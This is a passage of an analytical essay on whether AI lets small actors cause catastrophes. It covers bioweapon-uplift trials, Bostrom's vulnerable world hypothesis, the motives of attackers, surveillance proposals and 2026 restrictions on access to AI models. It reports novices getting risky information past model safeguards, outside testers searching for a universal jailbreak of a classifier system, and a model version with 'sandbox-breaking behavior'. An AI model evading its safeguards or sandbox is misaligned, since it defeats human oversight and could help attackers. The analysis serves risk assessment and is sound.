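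The deadliest known biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and another 17 people fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before he could face trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of expertise and access to a state's laboratory, which most people can't get, so he wasn't the kind of small actor the asymmetry argument is about.

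A death toll of five is also little evidence about contagious weapons. Neither anthrax nor the other biological weapons Aum tried to use normally spread from person to person. The record therefore supports Kelly for weapons that have to reach each victim separately, but it doesn't show what would happen if a small actor obtained a contagious one.

### What the trials with novices found

AI models are already very good at answering questions about biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. But nobody knew whether its answers would help a beginner in a laboratory.

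Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and spent eight weeks on the tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, without guidance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

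So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect of AI. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

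The trial left out two of the hardest parts of a real attempt, getting materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants also did the tasks as separate exercises, not as one project. Even the nine who succeeded may have been far from able to make a virus on their own.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Some people had taken the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. In one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have made the right choices on the computer before they started the practical work, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and counting just those people raises the success rate in the practical work to 41%. The true rate may be lower,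 since those who chose badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

AI helped much more in a study done entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

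These contrasting results suggest that AI helps more with analysis than with physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion and adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Neither trial measured how much AI helps with the laboratory work of experienced biologists, who would need the least help.

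Companies have also had novices write attack plans for experts to grade. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, novices with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study for Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some participants used a model from the start, some used one only to revise plans they had written without it, and some never used one. The graders didn't know who had used AI. The study confirmed a meaningful uplift for radiological attacks but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

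A good grade for a plan doesn't mean its author could carry it out, and Aum's failures suggest how large the gap between planning and execution can be. The scenarios in the Amazon study also required only 100 casualties, far short of a million. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another small planning trial, which compared the company's new model with Kimi K3 rather than web search. That comparison is a sensible way to judge whether releasing the model would add to the danger, but it doesn't measure how much the model helps people beyond what they could do without AI. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

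*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the fullest official review of the evidence, came out in February 2026, shortly before the Active Site results. It found that AI matched or exceeded experts on many relevant tests, but that "substantial uncertainty" remained about the actual risk. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Controlled studies suggested that AI could help substantially more than the internet alone. The report called for larger studies to confirm this, but Active Site's larger trial did not confirm it.

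That isn't conclusive, because the models it tested are now well over a year old. Researchers also have to work with harmless substitutes, since a realistic study of weapons could break national laws or international treaties, and much of the relevant information is secret. Bengio and colleagues note that specialised biological AI tools have fewer protections than general models. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

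Even a large uplift might not raise the danger proportionally, because skill is only one of the obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. This is an opinion, but it is a reasonable warning against treating success in a laboratory task as the probability of a disaster.

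Automation could reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its supplies and deal with equipment failures, and its makers haven't shown that a novice could use it for dangerous work. If such laboratories become common, trials of what beginners can do by hand will be a less useful guide to the risk.

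### Killing selected people

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Brian Fishman (2026) expects AI to help small groups mainly with discriminate violence, meaning attacks on chosen people or kinds of people, often from a distance, rather than with mass-casualty attacks. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and later co-founded Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies. He acknowledges that this gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

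Fishman argues that terrorists can use weapons that an army would reject. An army worries about missing its target or killing the wrong people, but many terrorists care much less, and they often attack undefended civilians. Free open-weight models may therefore be good enough for them long before anyone would trust such models on a battlefield. He thinks attacks with autonomous or partly autonomous drones will probably happen within the next few years.

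This forecast fits the record better than omniviolence does, because the attacks it predicts require neither a laboratory nor ten million drones. They are also a serious threat that governments focused on pandemics could neglect. But the forecast supports the damage premise, not the severity premise, because an attack that kills a minister or several dozen people in a market is well within Kelly's limit.

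Targeted violence could still lead to a catastrophe if governments reacted badly. In 1914 a small group of conspirators murdered Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, and the war that followed killed more than 15 million people. States did almost all of that killing, and the assassin used an ordinary pistol, so the case is weak evidence that cheap new technology makes catastrophe more likely. Cheap technology might add to this danger mainly by making attacks harder to trace, since a government that blamed the wrong country could start a war over a fairly small attack.

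## How many people would use such power

The motive premise is that some of the people who gain the means to cause a catastrophe will use them. Most people accept this with little argument, because in a large enough group someone will do almost anything. Pinker objected that hardly anyone who wants mass destruction is able to cause it. The premise therefore depends on how many people have, or could soon have, both the desire and the ability.

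### Easy nukes

The best-known case for the premise is a thought experiment in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It starts with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

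Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal either. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, governments regain control through constant police raids and on-the-spot executions, and people live without electricity or glass.

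Bostrom generalises from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people belong to the "apocalyptic residual", his term for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

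Bostrom calls a technology like easy nukes a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that it is so destructive and easy to use that, by default, the apocalyptic residual would very probably use it to devastate civilisation. A weapon can qualify by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom doubts it would last more than a few years.

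Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A disaster could kill several million people and still fall far short of this.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such a technology is extremely unlikely ever to appear. Nielsen thinks there are many positions between the two.

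Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, whose grains each have a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would rarely have seen a fire. Until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, they would find it absurd that a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks easy nukes are too silly to discuss, but it gives no reason to believe that Earth has an equivalent. Bostrom's hypothesis has also drawn attention because it leads him to consider near-total surveillance. The economist Robin Hanson criticised the argument in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

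### A million people at one in a million

Bostrom appeals to the law of large numbers. If a randomly chosen person has even a tiny chance of wanting to destroy a city, someone in a large enough population will almost certainly want to.

The calculation is short. Suppose N people are capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of trying and succeeding in a given year. The chance that a particular person doesn't is 1 − p. If their actions are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

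1 − (1 − p)^N

With some illustrative values, this gives:

| Capable people (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | At least one in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% |

Nobody has measured N or p for any weapon that could cause a catastrophe. N may still be zero for small actors without access to a state's laboratory.

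The formula explains why people with similar intuitions can reach opposite conclusions. To most people, one in a million and one in a hundred million both mean "hardly anyone". But with a million capable people, the first implies an average of one catastrophe a year, and the second implies one a century.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. The figure is a guess, and it can't be used directly in the formula, because many people who would be willing to destroy a city will never try.

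He also argues that changing people's motives would do little good. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be one, if a single attacker could kill everybody, or more than a thousand, if each could kill a million people.

Suppose the number required could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number required falls between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance that halving is enough is 0.3/4, or 7.5%.

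When pN is small, the formula gives a yearly risk of roughly pN, so halving p halves the risk. This differs from Bostrom's result because he assumes that the technology is already easy enough for the whole residual to use. As long as few people are able to use the technology, as still seems true of biological weapons, reducing the number who want to use it lowers the risk by much more than his 5% or 10%.

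### What the formula leaves out

The assumption of independence fails most seriously when one unknown fact determines everybody's chances. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody outside a state laboratory can make a certain weapon, and a 10% chance that a million people can, each with a yearly probability of one in 100,000 of using it successfully. The average value of p is one in a million, so the formula gives a risk of 63% a year. The true figure is about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that all million people would fail for the same reason. Much of the disagreement about biology is over facts of this kind, so a calculation that uses an average p can greatly overstate the risk of disaster.

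Attackers also copy one another. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that murderers seem to follow fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in later decades, though no new technology explains the change. If attacks come in groups of ten, an average of one attack a year means one group every ten years, and the chance of any attack in a given year is about 10%, down from 63% if attacks were independent. Clustering is better if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, but worse with easy nukes, where the danger comes from many attacks and a society would have less time to recover between them.

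Copying can also change p. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, people everywhere would be more likely to think of doing the same. The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that its membership is no more fixed than that of the richest 1%, and that totalitarianism drives people into it. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

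Ćirković is surely right that people's experiences affect how many of them want revenge on the world, though the novel he cites is no better as evidence than the one Joy used. Harsh measures against would-be attackers could therefore create some new ones.

The formula also leaves out defenders. People react to failed and small attacks, which should lower N or p, so the ten-year figures in the table may well be too high. This helps only if the early attacks fail or do limited damage. Defenders can also respond slowly, or in ways that create new risks. Amodei cites a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after 11 September 2001, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock his captain out.

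### People who already have the power to kill

Airline pilots offer a rough check on p, because each of them could kill a hundred or more people on almost any working day. Investigators have concluded that pilots deliberately crashed two airliners with passengers on board in the past 20 years: the Germanwings flight and a Mozambican one in 2013. Assuming about 300,000 airline pilots at any time, that is two cases in six million pilot-years, or about one in three million per pilot per year. Counting two other crashes that many people suspect were deliberate would double the rate.

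If a million people had the means of catastrophe and each had a one in three million chance per year of using it successfully, the risk would be 28% a year. That is probably far too high. Crashing an airliner takes a pilot a few minutes and no preparation, and the pilots who have done it seem mainly to have wanted to die. People willing to spend months preparing to kill millions of strangers must be much rarer. But airlines screen their pilots, and nobody would screen a million people who had downloaded a tool. If willingness to cause a catastrophe were a hundred times rarer than willingness to crash an airliner with passengers on board, the risk would be about 0.3% a year.

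Military officers with access to nuclear weapons are closer to Bostrom's thought experiment. Bostrom notes that during the Cold War, more American officers could physically launch nuclear weapons than had the authority to, but none of them launched one.

This record provides limited reassurance. If there were a thousand such officers at a time for 40 years (invented figures), it would rule out only a yearly chance per officer above about one in 13,000, so p could still be 75 times as high as one in a million. Armed forces also choose these officers carefully and often require two people to act together, so their record is weak evidence about strangers acting alone.

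### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei's main addition to the argument is that the ability to cause mass destruction and the wish to do so have tended not to go together. Someone able to release a plague today, he says, is probably a resourceful person with a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill as many people as possible usually lacks the ability. Amodei fears that an AI model could give the loner the expert's ability by guiding him through the work step by step.

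If he is right, AI raises N by making more people capable, and it raises the average p because the newcomers are more dangerous than the experts.

In an invented example, 10,000 experts each have a one-in-ten-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe, for a total annual risk of 0.1%. A tool then makes another million people capable of causing one. If the newcomers are no more inclined to mass murder than the experts, the risk rises to about 10%. If they are ten times as inclined, it rises to 63%. The increase in capable people alone multiplies the risk by nearly a hundred, and the newcomers' worse motives multiply it by less than seven. Amodei's fear could therefore be justified even if ability and motive were unrelated.

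Little evidence supports a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei's own examples, such as Theodore Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, had both. He replies that they became famous because such people are rare. He also admits that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but attributes this to selection. If an attack takes great skill, everyone who succeeds will be skilled, even if skilled people are much less likely to try.

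The reply about selection is logically sound, but it means that successful attackers can't be evidence for his view. To test that view, researchers would have to compare everyone who wanted to carry out such an attack, including those who failed or never started, with the general population. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog came closer to this by studying members of violent Islamist groups, whether or not their attacks had succeeded. They found that engineers were heavily over-represented and doubted that recruitment for technical skill was the main reason. The finding may not apply to virologists or to people acting alone, but it counts against any general rule that people with technical ability avoid violence.

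Amodei's best evidence that skill and motive rarely go together is weak. He notes that people with little skill often commit the crimes that require little, such as school shootings. But nearly everyone lacks a virologist's skills, so nearly all school shooters would lack them even if skill and motive were unrelated.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that violent people may not want to use the weapons that AI makes available. A disease might infect the attacker, it can't easily single out the people he hates, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. Making one could also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for no clear reason and ideological terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, can be very patient. He doesn't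 expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks there is a serious risk of a major one within a few years of that point.

Attackers' impatience is probably a better safeguard in biology than in software. The amateur who broke into 14 companies gave his AI agents vague instructions and left the tedious parts to them. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would still have to do much of the laboratory work himself for weeks, and good advice from a model wouldn't make him more persistent. Automated laboratories could weaken this safeguard.

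### What violent groups want

Most violent groups have aims that a catastrophe would defeat. A group that wants a government to change its policy needs that government to survive, and one that wants a territory for its own people needs those people to survive.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) identified three kinds of belief that could plausibly lead a group to seek human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Some people believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Some extreme environmentalists think humanity must disappear so that the rest of nature can flourish, and a group called RISE planned to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Some versions of the view that reducing suffering matters most imply that ending all human life would be best, although Kallenborn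 and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted such a view.

Few groups hold such beliefs, and fewer still think they must bring about the end themselves. A group's members would usually all have to share the motive, so a group that wants to destroy the world is much less likely than an individual who does. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or global collapse is "extremely low" in the near to medium term.

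Their conclusion is less reassuring about catastrophes that stop short of extinction. A group could want to kill millions of people in an enemy country while intending to survive. Al-Qaeda had political and religious aims and many supporters to consider, but as Bostrom points out, it still tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. The number of groups that might accept a few million deaths must be larger than the number that want everyone dead, though probably still small.

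Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have a strong reason to avoid indiscriminate mass killing, because they would lose recruits, money and legitimacy. This restraint is much weaker for a sect that has cut itself off from everyone else, or a group whose supporters live far from the people it wants to kill.

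Terrorists have mostly chosen simple weapons, too. The Provisional IRA set off many of its bombs with a cheap Swiss timer designed to remind motorists about parking meters. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never shown that it could use them in a serious attack. Many later terrorists used knives and vehicles. Nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

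This record is good evidence that terrorists don't automatically adopt every dangerous technology. They have adopted new ways of communicating, such as television and social media, much faster than new ways of killing. A knife is also more reliable than an unfamiliar weapon.

A preference for easy weapons doesn't rule out new ones. Dynamite was a recent invention when revolutionaries took it up in the late nineteenth century, and they used it because it was powerful and fairly easy to get. If AI made a complicated weapon easy to produce, the same preference might lead terrorists to it. They would still have reason to avoid weapons they couldn't test or control, a problem that applies much more to diseases than to drones.

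Kempkey and colleagues expect terrorists' behaviour to change in this way. They divide expected harm into the rate of attempts, the success rate and the severity of a successful attack. For now, they consider it only a "realistic possibility" that AI help with planning will lead to more attempts at catastrophic terrorism, but they think an increase will become likely as AI agents improve. These ratings reflect their confidence that the rate will rise, not the size of the rise. Attackers did use AI to plan several attacks in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made those attacks more effective than older methods would have.

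### Loners and accidents

The need for shared beliefs and local support restrains organisations far more than it restrains isolated individuals, who have no recruits to lose and nobody to persuade. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it "almost certain" that among eight billion people, at least a handful will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They take some comfort in how much harder this would be for an individual than for a group.

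AI could reduce that comfort. If software can do the work of the missing colleagues, a loner gets some of a group's ability without its restraints. The history of terrorist organisations is therefore a poor guide to what well-equipped individuals would do, and the history of lone killers is a better one. Most lone killers have attacked a particular place or people they resented, which again suggests that the wish to kill millions is very rare. But the evidence about them is too imprecise to show whether one person in a million has that wish or one in a hundred million, and the difference matters if a million people are capable of acting on it.

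People can also cause a catastrophe by accident, without any motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote Rees's warning that if millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, "even one person's error" could kill everyone. The same formula applies, with p as the yearly chance that a person causes a catastrophe by mistake. The well-meaning majority may add more to the risk than the few who are malicious.

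Bostrom's separate Type-0 category covers technologies with a hidden risk that would devastate civilisation without anyone intending harm. He uses Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, to illustrate how experts can miss such a risk. The scientists expected an explosion equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and 8 million at most, but it reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

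A state made the mistake at Castle Bravo. A small actor would need some ordinary reason to handle anything so dangerous, and a hobbyist has no use for a nuclear bomb or a pandemic virus. But people often release software whose behaviour they don't fully understand, as Robert Morris did with his worm.

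## What the argument is used to justify

The asymmetry argument depends on all five of its premises, so making any one of them false would defeat it. Most proposed responses target one particular premise.

| Premise | Response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Restrict access to the means | Screening DNA orders, limiting who can use the strongest AI models |
| Damage | Harden targets and keep backups | Manual controls at power stations, offline copies of data |
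| Defence | Give defenders new tools first | Letting software maintainers search for flaws with a model before its public release |
| Severity | Limit the worst outcomes | Outbreak monitoring, vaccines, spare parts for the power grid |
| Motive | Deter and detect attackers | Prosecution, surveillance |

Few of these measures would make a premise completely false, but combining them can reduce the risk further. Restricting access lowers the number of capable people, and deterrence lowers each one's chance of causing a catastrophe. If four independent measures each halved the risk, they would cut it to a sixteenth. They would achieve less if an attacker could get round several of them at once, for instance by downloading an AI model that nobody restricts or monitors.

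Some of these responses would be useful even if the argument were wrong. Backup generators help in storms, outbreak monitoring helps in natural pandemics, and an organisation that can work by hand for a week would cope better with an accident like CrowdStrike's. Surveillance and restrictions on useful technology are much harder to justify without a real threat from small actors, and they cause most of the controversy.

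### Bostrom's four ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance.

He thinks a general halt to technology is hopeless, because it would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours holding back particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. He calls this differential technological development. It can't help much if a weapon has no good defence at any level of technology, though a delay might still be useful.

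Changing people's motives does little once anyone can easily use a weapon, but Bostrom thinks it could help in the first few years, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Better screening of applicants to those laboratories could then noticeably lower the risk. This is one of his more practical suggestions because biology may be at roughly this stage now. The screening would probably have to be very good, since the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters had worked in the Army's own biodefence laboratory.

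Bostrom puts more weight on policing and global governance. Police would have to stop almost every individual or small group that began to prepare an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment could deter. If the weapon could start a pandemic, every country would need to do this, because attackers could work in any country that refused and the disease would spread from there.

### The high-tech panopticon

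As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design that let a guard watch any inmate at any time. In his scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software blurs intimate body parts in the video, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the video and can question the wearer or send the police.

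Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. False alarms might be a bigger problem than the price. If the software wrongly flagged each of eight billion people only once in ten years, officers would have to check more than two million false alarms a day. Some preparations would also look innocent. A dangerous biology experiment might look the same on camera as a useful one, and Bostrom accepts that whether the scheme is feasible depends on whether observers can tell the two apart.

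He also mentions locking people up in advance, perhaps anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent. If the prisoners included all of the roughly 8,000 people he guesses are in the apocalyptic residual, there could be 800,000 prisoners. He expects the public would support something like this after a few great cities had been destroyed.

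Bostrom does not recommend building any of it. He offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments, and says the case for such powers is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people bland and cautious, and that a world government might fall permanently under a bad ideology. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. But a government that can watch everybody can also watch its critics, and nobody has explained how to create the power he defends without also making that possible. If Ćirković is right about totalitarianism, the panopticon could also create some new attackers.

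### Is there a trend at all?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small actors are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he lists guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, and says he has yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality in 2018. Sandberg found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and he found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

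The record of deaths since then still supports Hanson. Nobody has a consistent series for financial losses from hacking, because estimates from 2000 and 2025 measure different things. But a lack of trend in past harm is weaker evidence about weapons that copy themselves, and lethality per dollar matters less to an attacker who can steal or download the finished weapon. It is still fair to put Hanson's challenge to people who state the trend as a fact and then ask for emergency powers.

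Hanson also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can be used on both sides. Suppose global surveillance would cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 3% to 1%, but would bring a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. These numbers are invented, but real ones would also be guesses, and small changes in them could reverse the conclusion. Hanson thinks governments have handled extreme scenarios particularly badly, as with the fears about nanotechnology. He isn't against governance in general, and wants to improve it so that people get its benefits with fewer drawbacks. Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger governance, which he considers already well known. Hanson objects that someone looking for new reasons to want more governance should also look for new reasons to want less.

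### Who decides what is worth giving up

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk from inside the field. Cremer worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, and Kemp at CSER in Cambridge. They argue that the field's most influential approach rests on three uncommon beliefs: that humans should explore becoming something more advanced, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the far future can matter more than the present. Anyone who thinks an enormous future is at stake can justify very large sacrifices today. Cremer and Kemp say this has led people to advocate dangerous measures, some of which could increase the risk of catastrophe.

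They also worry about securitisation, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival to justify extraordinary measures. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, draw on a wider range of people, and let democratic processes shape the policies.

The asymmetry argument doesn't depend on any of those three beliefs, because almost every moral view counts millions of deaths as terrible. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore applies to the decision that follows the five premises, about how much privacy or access to technology is worth giving up for a small reduction in risk, and not to the premises themselves. Expertise in pandemics or computer security doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision for everybody else.

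### One model, two levels of access

AI companies already restrict access to some of their models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. This approach targets two premises of the argument by making the most dangerous abilities harder for a small actor to get and giving defenders an early start.

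Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check what people ask Fable to do. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and found none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepts that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible, and tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they succeed. It also keeps all traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

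The classifiers also interfere with legitimate work. At first, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a newer version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks did little for safety.

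Organisations can now apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company had made Mythos 5 available in its security product in August and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Volunteers who maintain widely used programs could benefit more from the fund than from the verification programmes, because they may have no organisation to apply for them and no time to fix the flaws a model finds.

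### The American measures of 2026

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to strengthen federal computer systems, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. He also told prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

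The order's most disputed part is a voluntary framework for the AI models with the strongest hacking abilities. A company can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

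Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone. The United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

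The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could turn Fable into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Days before the order, Amodei had himself said the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Both models were back online by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

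OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it more widely after officials agreed. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that a framework isn't voluntary if companies have seen what may happen when they refuse. His organisation, a progressive think tank, strongly opposes the administration, but he accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Otherwise, he says, a president could secretly give one party's campaign a new model before an election and keep it from the other.

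By October the government still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether companies may share them with other governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving from open politics to national security. Cremer and Kemp feared something similar, although the immediate worry here was hacking rather than human extinction.

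### Published weights

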